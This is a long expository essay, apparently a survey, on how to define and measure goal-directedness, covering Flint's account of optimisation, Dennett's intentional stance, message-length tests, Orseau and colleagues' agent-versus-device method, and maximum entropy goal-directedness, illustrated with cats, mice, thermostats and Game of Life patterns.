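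Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, its owner would at that moment put down some salmon, which the cat prefers. Then the cat would not catch the mouse. We could require the cat to keep its present desires long enough to act on them, but something outside the cat, such as a shadow that confuses it, might still interfere. We could not exclude every obstacle by listing them, because the list would never end. And if an obstacle is whatever prevents the catch, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

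The opposite error, ascribing a goal that the animal does not have, is also possible. If a bird of prey always misses slightly and so wounds its victims without killing them, its actual and hypothetical behaviour fits the goal of wounding perfectly, even though it is trying to kill. Similarly, the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream had one appeared, though it was not crouching there for cream.

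Tugby suggests that we stop trying to reduce goals to anything else. Perhaps a goal-directed system has a real property of being directed at something, and this property explains what the system would do in various circumstances. Its behaviour in those circumstances would then be a symptom of the goal, not the goal itself. That seems the right lesson for ascribing goals in practice. A doctor can diagnose an illness from symptoms that do not define it, and someone who has watched the cat with mice, salmon and cream similarly has good evidence of what it is waiting for. But treating directedness as basic does not by itself tell us which systems have it, so we still need a way to decide whether the pendulum does.

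### Flint's definition

Alex Flint treats the pendulum differently. *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation, not goals, and Flint accepts that the definition includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, as long as the ball counts as a weak case.

He begins with a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from an estimate $x$ and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$, whose slope is $4x(x^2-2)$:

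$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \cdot 4x\,(x^2 - 2).$$

If someone overwrites the estimate with another number while the program is running, the later steps will bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a value were changed like this.

Flint generalises this by describing the whole physical system at once. The *configuration space* is the set of all possible arrangements of the system's parts. The *target set* $T$ is the set of configurations that the system tends towards. The *basin of attraction* $B$ contains $T$ and all the other configurations from which the system tends towards $T$. A *perturbation* is a change that somebody or something makes to the configuration during the process. An optimising system tends to move into $T$ from anywhere in $B$, where $T$ is small compared with $B$, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

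The size of the basin is a matter of fact, and it is easy to get wrong. With Flint's step size, the program reaches its target from positive starting estimates up to about 15.8, a wide range for a target of a single number. Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can represent, but a starting estimate of −1 leads to the negative root, 0 stays where it is, and 100 sends the program further away at each step.

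The definition does not start by dividing a system into an agent and its environment. Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, a power source, materials and plans. Left alone, the contents tend to turn into a house. If someone sneaks in at night and takes down a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. The chamber as a whole has this tendency, and an observer can recognise it without deciding which atoms belong to the builders.

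Unlike optimisation power, this definition needs no baseline, and it needs no preference ordering either, since the target is wherever the system tends to go. Three scales then describe how optimising systems differ:

- *Robustness* is the number of respects in which one can disturb the system, and the size of the disturbances it can absorb.
- *Duality* is the extent to which one part does the optimising and another part undergoes it.
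- *Retargetability* is the extent to which a tiny physical change would give an equally robust system with a different target.

The table applies these terms to three systems. Flint works through the ball and the house but mentions heat regulation only in passing.

| | Ball in a valley | Heated room with a thermostat | House and builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target set | Ball at the bottom | Room at about 20 degrees | House that matches the plans |
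| Basin of attraction | Ball anywhere in the valley | Any conditions the heating can cope with | Any arrangement with healthy builders and usable materials |
| Survives | A push | An open window | The loss of a wall |
| Does not survive | Reshaping the ball into a cube | A cut wire | Destruction of the materials |
| Duality | Low | High: the thermostat and heater act on the air | High: the builders act on the materials |
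| Small change that moves the target | None | A turn of the dial | A change to the plans |

A change can make a system more robust in one respect and less robust in another. If we add a robot to the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, it will lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it before. But the system is now vulnerable to changes in the robot's code. Flipping one sign might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead, whereas no comparably small change would make gravity do that.

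Flint concludes that there is a gradient between systems that optimise and systems that do not. Nagel thought that if the pendulum counted, the concept would apply to almost everything and become superfluous. Treating optimisation as a matter of degree avoids that result, just as temperature is a useful concept although everything has one. The wiki page *Defining optimization* similarly counts simple attractors as optimisers and calls the more interesting cases agents. But a scale of optimisation does not determine how far up it a system must be before it has a goal. Flint classifies a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent.

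### Where the definition strains

The clause "despite perturbations" adds something to the definition only when perturbations are repeated. A single push can't change whether a system qualifies. If the system is still in its basin after the push, the rest of the definition already implies that it will reach the target, and if it is outside the basin, the definition doesn't require it to. But a ball that someone kicks every second may never settle at the bottom of a valley, even if no kick sends it out. Applying the clause to such cases requires specifying how strong and how frequent the disturbances are, which means measuring robustness and not just requiring it.

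A gas spreading through a box raises a different difficulty. It reaches an even distribution from almost any start, and if someone squeezes it into a corner, it spreads out again. Flint considers the corresponding case of the whole universe drifting towards maximum entropy, or maximum disorder. He calls this at best an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all possible configurations are already disordered. For example, if each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, about 96 per cent of the possible arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left, so a roughly even distribution hardly counts as a target. This answer works well, but it depends on comparing the size of the target with the size of the full set of possible arrangements.

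Those sizes depend on how one describes the system. A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that one can add dummy dimensions to any description and stipulate that they return to zero at every step. Adding $n$ two-valued variables this way makes the basin $2^n$ times as large while the target stays the same size, so even a trivial system can look like an optimiser of any strength. The same problem arises in real hardware, so Flint could not avoid it by replying that he requires real physical configurations. A program that sets a 64-bit variable to zero takes about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ starting values to one, compared with 256 for an 8-bit variable, but nobody would consider it a greater achievement.

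Using the most detailed description available does not solve this problem. In classical mechanics, if the description of a closed system includes the position and velocity of every particle, the set of states it might be in never shrinks. The ball comes to rest only because friction transfers its motion to many molecules, and the range of their possible movements grows as the range of the ball's possible positions shrinks. The target is small compared with the basin only in a description that leaves the molecules out. The definition doesn't specify what to describe, so somebody has to choose, which makes it less independent of the observer than it first appears. The choice is usually easy, since people care where the ball is and not how its molecules are moving.

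The empty mousehole also remains a problem. Since Flint's system includes the surroundings, a sealed room with a cat and no mouse does not tend towards any configuration in which the cat has caught a mouse. The room is outside the basin, and the cat's waiting makes no difference under the definition. Flint can reply that a room with a mouse in it would be different, but this is the counterfactual repair again, and it requires singling out the cat as the thing to carry over from one room to the other.

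### A test in a toy world

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) applies concepts of optimisation to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Everything else follows from these rules, and nothing in the grid marks off an agent from its surroundings.

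To ask what a pattern would do elsewhere, one therefore has to say what it means to put it there. The method takes a pattern $p$, a surrounding board $c$ called the context, and a mask that marks a hole in the board. Placing the pattern in the hole gives a new board, $c(p)$. Let $C$ be a set of contexts and $P$ a set of boards that serves as the target. Then

$$p \text{ is robust for } P \text{ within } C \iff \text{for every } c \in C,\ \text{the run that starts from } c(p) \text{ reaches } P.$$

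The basin of attraction for a given target is the largest set $C$ for which this holds. Disturbances are part of the context. For example, to test whether a pattern can withstand being hit at step 50, one includes a board on which something is already travelling towards the pattern and will reach it at that step.

A pattern called an eater fits the definition well. When a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally across the grid, runs into an eater, the glider disappears and the eater recovers its shape. Many boards with gliders heading towards the eater end up as the same board with only the eater on it, much as the ball reaches the bottom of the valley from many positions. A glider by itself is more like a satellite, because a collision can send it in a new direction and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

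The study also found that the definition is too broad. Its first version counted the empty board as an optimising system, because a few scattered live cells die out and leave it empty again. But any finite pattern can survive the addition of a few distant cells that die out, so every finite pattern would qualify by that standard, and the example was withdrawn. Any pattern would also be robust within every context if the target included every board that contains the pattern at the start. Only the requirement that the target be small prevents this, and the study leaves "size" undefined. It considers counting the boards in the target, counting their live cells, and measuring the length of the shortest program that describes them, but finds none of these clearly correct.

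A pattern is retargetable if a small change to it would make it robust for a different target. A glider gun, which sends out a stream of gliders, can be turned to fire into any quarter of the board. Turning it is a small change when measured by the length of its description, but not when measured by the number of cells that differ. A pattern that works as a general computer is retargetable by either measure, since changing its input changes what it computes.

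That example suggests a conflict between two of Flint's scales. If a small change to the input gives the computer a new target, a stray glider that hits the input might also change the target. Making a system easier for its owner to redirect may therefore make it easier to redirect by accident. The study presents this as speculation and does not prove a general trade-off. A locked cover over a thermostat's dial suggests that the conflict is avoidable, because it protects the dial from accidental changes while the owner can still unlock it.

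### Goals in living things

Philosophers of biology have recently returned to the question of what separates an organism from a pendulum. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock look for the answer outside the organism. In their theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that guides it, as a sugar gradient guides a bacterium swimming in it. If something knocks the bacterium aside, it is usually still in the gradient and can find its way again. This explains persistence and plasticity without assuming that the bacterium has a plan. But a pendulum also moves in a field, that of gravity, so a guiding field is not enough to distinguish an organism from a pendulum.

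Other accounts start from the possibility of error. If a pendulum stops halfway because its pivot has rusted, something may have gone wrong for the clock's owner, but not for the pendulum. Jonathan Hill, David Oderberg and colleagues treat the capacity to make mistakes as a mark of living things and their goals.

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to explain where the standard of error comes from. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, and its parts depend on one another to do this. The heart ought to pump at a certain rate because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need it to in order to keep going. Barandiaran and Rama think behaviour has a similar organisation. A habit maintains itself, somewhat as a river carves the bed that then channels its water. A single habit is more like a parasite than a self, but in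 a large web of habits that rely on one another, an action can help or harm the whole web.

Within this web, a goal is a temporary attractor, a state towards which behaviour tends. Barandiaran and Rama list three minimal requirements for an action to have a goal. Something must start the action in relation to the goal. During the action, the animal must compensate for disturbances or try another approach. Finally, the action must end in a way that makes sense given the goal, whether the animal registers success and moves on, persists, or gives up.

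The last requirement, which Flint's definition and the earlier accounts of persistence lack, helps with the example of the cat. If goals are temporary, the cat that leaves the mousehole for salmon had one goal and then another. Its waiting, and its leaving when no mouse comes, are then evidence about the first goal even though it never caught anything. The requirement also excludes a pendulum, which neither registers that it has arrived nor gives up.

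On this account, the standard of error depends on self-maintenance. Thermostats and chess programs do not rebuild themselves, so the account implies that their errors are at most errors for somebody else. This may be right about what matters to a system, but it seems too strict as a condition for ascribing goals, because a chess program changes its plan when its opponent blocks it and stops when it has given checkmate.

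## Goals as the description that best predicts behaviour

Someone playing against a chess program can usually best predict its next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do in its position. Daniel Dennett built an account of belief and desire on this method of prediction. On his view, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational pursuer of that goal, whatever goes on inside it.

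### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move.

From the *physical stance*, one starts with the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to follow the current through every component until a move appears. This would work in principle, but there are far too many components for anyone to do it. From the *design stance*, one ignores the materials, assumes that each part will do its job, and works through the program's instructions, which requires a copy of the program. From the *intentional stance*, one ignores the program too. One ascribes to the computer certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and certain information (where the pieces stand), and predicts that it will make the most reasonable move given both.

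These shortcuts can fail. We can predict from an alarm clock's design when it will ring, but not what it will do if someone fills it with liquid helium. Predictions from the intentional stance fail when the machine breaks down or is poorly designed. People playing against a chess program accept this risk because, even in 1971, the best programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance seldom identifies the exact move, but it rules out most of the alternatives. According to *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

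The same person can use all three stances on the same computer when playing against it, programming it and repairing it. None of the stances depends on whether the computer is conscious. If someone objects that it has no real beliefs, Dennett is willing to call them "belief-analogues" instead, because the predictions are the same.

*True Believers*, which became a chapter of Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), turns the idea into a method of prediction. The predictor first treats the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The prediction is that the system will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, nearly everyone will correctly predict which way it goes without knowing anything about its brain.

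### The lectern and the thermostat

Almost anything fits this recipe if we can choose the beliefs and desires afterwards. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, as this one does. But everyone already knew that it would stay put, and Dennett chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The ascription adds no predictive power, so it fails. The same reasoning rules out the cheese-craving stone.

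The thermostat is harder to judge. Dennett is willing to say that it turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, although an engineer who understands the device doesn't need to describe it this way. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but points out that it has no concept of heat. The same mechanism would regulate the water level if someone connected it to a water tank, and could regulate speed on a train, so it regulates temperature only because it is connected to the room and the boiler.

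He then imagines improving the device so that it can detect whether people in the room are shivering, infer from a little geography that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. It would be very hard to use this machine to regulate a water tank, so it is much clearer that its goal is a warm room. The improvements also make the intentional stance more useful, because a full description of the mechanism is now very long, while "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" is as short as before.

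### Counting the bits

Dennett does not say how much predictive power is enough. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* provides a test, which is that ascribed preferences must shorten the description of events. Suppose one observer has to tell another exactly what a system did, and begins by stating the system's goal and how competent it is. The ascription passes the test if this makes the whole message shorter, including the part that states the goal. Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation.

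Suppose two observers watch a mouse on a board of 64 by 64 squares (4,096 in all). They put it down in 20 different places and record its first five moves from each, which gives 100 moves. Both observers know the starting places. The mouse can move in four directions, so listing the moves one by one takes 2 bits per move, or 200 bits altogether.

Now suppose that the mouse always moves closer to one particular square. Naming the square costs 12 bits, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. We allow another 4 bits for competence, enough to pick one of 16 levels of reliability. If the goal is some way above the mouse and to its right, moving up and moving right serve equally well, and it takes 1 bit to say which it did. As long as two moves serve equally well at every step, the message costs

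$$12 + 4 + (100 \times 1) = 116 \text{ bits},$$

a saving of 84.

Naming the goal saves fewer bits when the mouse is unreliable. If one move in ten takes it further from the square, each move takes about 1.47 bits on average to describe, and the whole message takes about 163. If the mouse goes wrong more than about 27 times in 100, naming the goal no longer saves anything. The record also has to be long enough, because even with a perfectly reliable mouse, the saving over the first 16 moves only offsets the 16 bits we used to describe the goal and the competence.

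A device that always moves left also produces a list of 100 moves, but "always left" describes the list in only a few bits. Adding that the device wants to be as far left as possible would make the message longer without improving any prediction. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a coin that always comes up heads. We have no reason to say that it wants to come up heads, because we can just say that it always does.

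The 20 starting places matter for the same reason. If we had recorded only one run, in which the mouse went up and to the right, the rule "up or right, at random" would have predicted its moves as well as the goal did, and with fewer bits. With 20 starting places on all sides of the goal, that rule needs a new pair of directions for each run. Specifying the pairs takes 40 bits, compared with 16 for the goal and the competence. Yudkowsky expects descriptions in terms of goals to work better in cases like this, where disturbing a system makes our predictions of its individual steps wrong, but not our prediction of where it will end up.

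The test also gives a plausible result for the pendulum, a problem case for accounts based on persistence. Gravity and friction predict both where the pendulum will stop and how it will get there, so adding that it wants to be at the bottom only lengthens the message. The cat at the empty mousehole is also less of a problem, because the hypothesis that it wants a mouse predicts that it will crouch there and watch, even if it never catches anything.

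Taken literally, though, the condition about better descriptions is too strict. Suppose a description of the mouse's brain took 10 million bits and predicted every move exactly. The message that names the goal takes 16 bits plus 1 per move, so after about 10 million moves the description of the brain would be shorter. The mouse would then no longer count as having a goal, just because we had watched it for long enough. It seems better to require only that no *simpler* mechanical description does as well. "Always left" could still rule out a goal, because it is simpler than one, but a complete description of the brain could not.

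### Whether the goal is only in the observer

Yudkowsky concedes that his conditions depend on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a set of moving parts, without needing the intentional stance. The main objection to the account is that goals then seem to belong to observers rather than systems, since the thermostat would have a goal for a novice but not for an engineer.

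In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This invited the objection that the same thing could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Ten years later he rejected that idea, arguing that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is a "perfectly objective" matter.

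The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Dennett with a story about Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do, particle by particle. To them we would be like thermostats. Dennett replies that Martians who saw only particles would not know what different movements with the same effect have in common. For example, when a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move, but countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

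Nozick could answer that this does not harm the Martians' predictions, since they could calculate the effects of the other movements too. They only lack a shortcut. Dennett therefore needs to show that the existence of a shortcut is a fact about the stockbroker, and not just about people who need one.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues for this with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program prints alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, which form vertical bars, and then adds varying amounts of random error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there are not too many exceptions. If one dot in ten has the wrong colour, the exceptions take about 420 bits. In the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions takes up all the bits that describing the bars would save. Dennett counts a pattern as real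 if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. If we wrote the same dots as a string of letters and digits, people would probably not notice the bars, but the short description would still exist.

He then applies the criterion to the Game of Life, where a pattern that works as a general computer could play chess against itself. The rules for individual cells predict the pattern's future perfectly, but using them would mean calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knows how to read the gliders as chess moves can instead work out White's best move and predict that the pattern will play it. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may damage the machine, but she does far less work.

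This is a good answer to Nozick, because the short description exists whether or not the Martians need it. But not every real pattern is a goal. "Always heads", for example, is a real pattern but not a goal. A pattern is a goal only if its short description mentions an outcome and the system's competence at reaching it, and no simpler description predicts the behaviour as well.

Dennett leaves the observer some choice about which beliefs and desires to ascribe. Suppose Jones and Brown predict Ella's behaviour from different accounts of her beliefs and desires. They usually agree, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Each dismisses his own failures as noise, and each does much better than chance in the long run. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs. Even if she does kill herself, Brown's account need not be better overall,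 since Jones's may predict her other actions better. The choice between them would then depend on practical matters, such as how much effort each takes to use and which mistakes do the most harm.

That is a large concession about which beliefs and goals Ella has, but it does not mean that any description will do. Dennett contrasts both accounts with astrology, which also offers people patterns to see in events, and remarks that people have got rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

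### What depends on the choice of model

Rajcic and Søgaard think that Dennett's approach rules out any objective measurement of goal-directedness. They give counterexamples to a particular formula and report an experiment on reading goals from a network's weights. Their general argument is that, under the intentional stance, several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They therefore conclude that such measures show only how well a model fits a system, and add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it.

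They also argue that there is no general way to say how specific a goal is. For example, the mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece. If we can describe a goal with a list of propositions, adding one more describes a slightly different goal, and it is hard to tell which of the two the system has.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. In that paper, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from an earlier definition of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and others. To be an agent, a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these conditions requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*:

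- **Boundary.** When a person uses a stick to feel her way, an observer can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- **Source of action.** A wrecking ball knocks over a wall, and we say that the wall did not do this itself. But whether a causal model of a situation contains an agent can depend on which variables we put into the model.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
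- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

These arguments could support the conclusion that whether a system has a goal depends on the class of models we choose, including the system's boundary, the variables and the candidate goals. They could instead support the conclusion that the question has no objective answer even after we have fixed that class.

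The arguments give good support to the claim that ascribing a goal depends on a model class. In the mouse example, the figure of 116 bits depends on treating the mouse's position as what matters, allowing single squares as goals, and giving every square a name of the same length. Someone who described the twitching of the mouse's whiskers instead would get a different number, and might find no goal at all.

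They still leave something objective. Whether naming a goal shortens the record depends on the code we use for our messages, but once we have fixed that code, the answer is a matter of arithmetic. An observer who looks for a goal may also fail to find one. There are $2^{200}$ possible records of 100 moves, and any code fixed in advance can describe at most about $2^{116}$ of them in 116 bits or fewer. If the mouse moved at random, the chance of saving at least 84 bits would therefore be about one in $2^{84}$, or one in 20 million billion billion. An observer who chooses the code after seeing the record can shorten any record, but this is the mistake that Dennett identified with the lectern.

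The argument about specificity is also weaker than it looks. An extra proposition makes the message longer, so it is worth including only if it improves the predictions. We can move the cheese to find out whether the mouse wants it or just that corner of the board. Someone who only wants to predict the mouse need not choose between two goals that no possible observation would distinguish. We can be unsure about such details and still be confident that the mouse is after food and not wandering at random.

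Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that the verdict depends on it. The choice is more arbitrary in some of their examples than in others. The dispute about adaptation seems to be mainly about the word, because both sides expect the same behaviour from the fixed rule. The boundary often makes little difference to the goal. If the person with the stick is making her way to the door, she is doing so whether or not we count the stick as part of her. Like the coin, the broken thermostat and the rock fail the message-length test because a simpler description predicts just as much. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be used to select frames, which would make the choice far from arbitrary, but they leave this to future work.

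The comparison with physics also suggests that a frame-dependent property can still be objective. A passenger may be at rest relative to her train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Both descriptions are correct, and a known rule converts one into the other. Nobody has yet supplied such a rule for agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof.

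For message lengths, there is a partial substitute. The philosopher Martínez has helped develop a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other information as input. By a standard result, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That number may be large enough to determine the verdict on a short record, but it does not grow as the record gets longer, while the saving from a good goal does. So two observers who start with different languages should agree about a clear case if they watch for long enough, though they may never agree about a borderline case such as the thermostat.

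Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their models and to use measures of goal-directedness only where those assumptions are appropriate. They do not conclude that the measures are fundamentally misguided. Their advice is good, and it is compatible with there being objective facts about which models predict well.

### Where the candidate goals come from

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects on more practical grounds that the intentional stance works only when we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We know roughly what goals people, mice and chess programs have, but not what goals a neural network with a trillion parameters would have. A theory of agency ought to settle whether our intuitions about human goals apply to such a network.

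Dennett offers a partial reply in a passage about a distant planet whose inhabitants are as unlike humans as possible. If they evolved by natural selection, we can work out what threatens and helps them, infer which goals would serve their survival and reproduction, and then predict what they will do. We can do this even if they share no human tastes, as long as we know what the selection process favoured. An AI system's training also favours certain behaviour, but any of several goals might lead the system to behave well in training.

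The best reply comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, where Yudkowsky suggests that if we do not know a system's goal, we can use some of our evidence to infer it and the rest to test it. With the mouse, we could use the first ten runs to find the square that fits best, and then predict the other ten. If we have found the right square, each of the last 50 moves takes 1 bit to encode instead of 2. We did not use those moves to choose the goal, so we cannot have chosen it to fit them.

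Prior knowledge would still help, but only by shortening the description of the goal. If we knew that mice always head for one of the four corners, naming the goal would take 2 bits instead of 12. Not knowing this adds 10 bits to the description, and ten more moves by a reliable mouse make up for them.

Ngo also objects that the stance doesn't account for systems that pursue a goal without taking the best actions. The 4 bits for competence deal with this in simple cases, since they let us ascribe a goal to a mouse that goes wrong one time in ten. They are less help with systematic mistakes. A mouse that confuses left with right will consistently move away from its goal, and we can't tell what has gone wrong from a single number for reliability. We would have to ascribe the confusion as well as the goal, which would take more bits.

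We need a list of candidate goals, and a failed search is evidence only against the goals on that list. If the mouse were patrolling between two distant squares, or keeping away from one, naming a single target square might not shorten our description of its moves, and we could wrongly conclude that it had no goal. For a mouse on a board, we can add such possibilities to the list, though naming a goal then takes a few more bits. It is much less clear what the list should contain for a large neural network.

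## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Counting bits rules out a goal when a simpler mechanical description predicts the behaviour equally well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It considers a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step, and describes the system in two ways. A *device* is a rule that maps what has happened so far directly to the next output. An *agent* has a utility function and chooses outputs that serve it. An observer works out how probable the recorded behaviour is under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

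### Agent or device

A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while a goal of reaching the ground would not by itself explain that path. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is much easier to describe as an agent. It plays well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead, but a mechanical description would have to list a huge number of weights, while its goal is simply to win.

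The observer does not know in advance which device or which agent she is watching, so she averages over all the candidates. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that devices give to the recorded outputs, and $M_g$ the average probability that agents give to them. If she starts with even odds, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Ideally, simpler candidates get more weight, with a description $\ell$ bits long weighted by $2^{-\ell}$. Agents may also make mistakes, so at each step an agent has some probability $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is not the best for its goal. The observer averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1.

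Suppose that something is moving right along an empty corridor towards a balloon, and it keeps moving right for ten more steps. For an agent that wants the balloon, each of these is the only best move. The average probability of ten best moves in a row is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{10}\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{11}.$$

If there are four balloons it might want, all equally likely beforehand, and only one of them lies ahead, then $M_g$ is about 1/44. A device that reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it would have faced the same situation ten times. If every way of dividing the probability among the four moves is equally likely beforehand, $M_d$ is $3!\,10!/13!$, or 1/286. The ratio is 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. With more than 26 balloons, the same movement would favour a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the result a subjective probability,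 which reflects the observer's background knowledge.

They tested the method on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices reacted to the last move and the kind of cell in front of the triangle, which together gave 24 situations. They moved the triangle along various paths and calculated how well each class predicted them. Each figure in the table is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the class gave to the path, so lower figures mean better predictions.

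| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
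| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the path of the wall-following triangle more simply than a desire to avoid walls does. The roundabout route to the blue balloon gives much stronger odds for an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, but that does not make it more goal-directed. The direct route provides less evidence because it is short and a simple device also predicts it fairly well.

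For the path that changes direction, the better description depends on which candidates are on the list. If every agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agents' figure rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and a device is the better description by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, which makes an agent the better description.

The random path shows another weakness. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 produces a figure of $100 \log 4 = 138.6$, which is better than either class achieves. The method gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device only because it has to choose between two poor descriptions.

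Judging simplicity by length alone also causes a problem. Given unlimited time, a short program can plan by trying everything. Adding this program to the description of a goal turns any agent into a device and lengthens the description by a fixed number of bits, so the agent description can never be shorter than the best device description by more than that number. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to compute. But the time agents spend planning is then not penalised, and almost everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they double the penalty on the length of the agent's goal, which seems rather arbitrary.

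### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does, instead of comparing the goal with a device. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), gives a degree of goal-directedness, so nobody has to decide whether the system is an agent.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid. The cheese is equally likely to be to the left or the right, and the mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it or away from it. The calculation starts from a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer picks the move as the decision to explain and getting the cheese as the target, then proposes a utility function, here +1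 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

The utility function alone does not predict what the mouse will do, because the mouse may be good or bad at getting what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for each level of success, measured as expected utility. Each prediction is the most random (highest-entropy) policy that attains that level. This assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its degree of success. For example, a mouse that always finds cheese on the right, but only 60 per cent of the time on the left, succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall. The most random policy that is equally successful moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time on both sides, because wanting cheese gives the mouse no reason to do better on the right.

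For a single decision, all these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, EU(a \mid s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, EU(a' \mid s)}},$$

where $EU(a \mid s)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\beta$ is called the rationality parameter. When $\beta$ is 0, the policy is random. As $\beta$ grows, the policy comes closer to always taking the best action, and when $\beta$ is negative, it favours bad actions. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of most random policies for a utility function $U$, and the system has $|A|$ possible actions at each step, then

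$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

This is the average score of the best prediction minus the score of random guessing.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its expected utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. (MacDermott and colleagues label the matching policy 0.8, which is the success rate.) The policy $\pi_\beta$ moves towards the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$, and this equals 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2$. So

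$$\mathrm{MEG} = (0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2) - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

MEG is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit. The mouse that does better on the right also scores 0.19 nats, since MEG counts only the regularities in behaviour that the goal explains.

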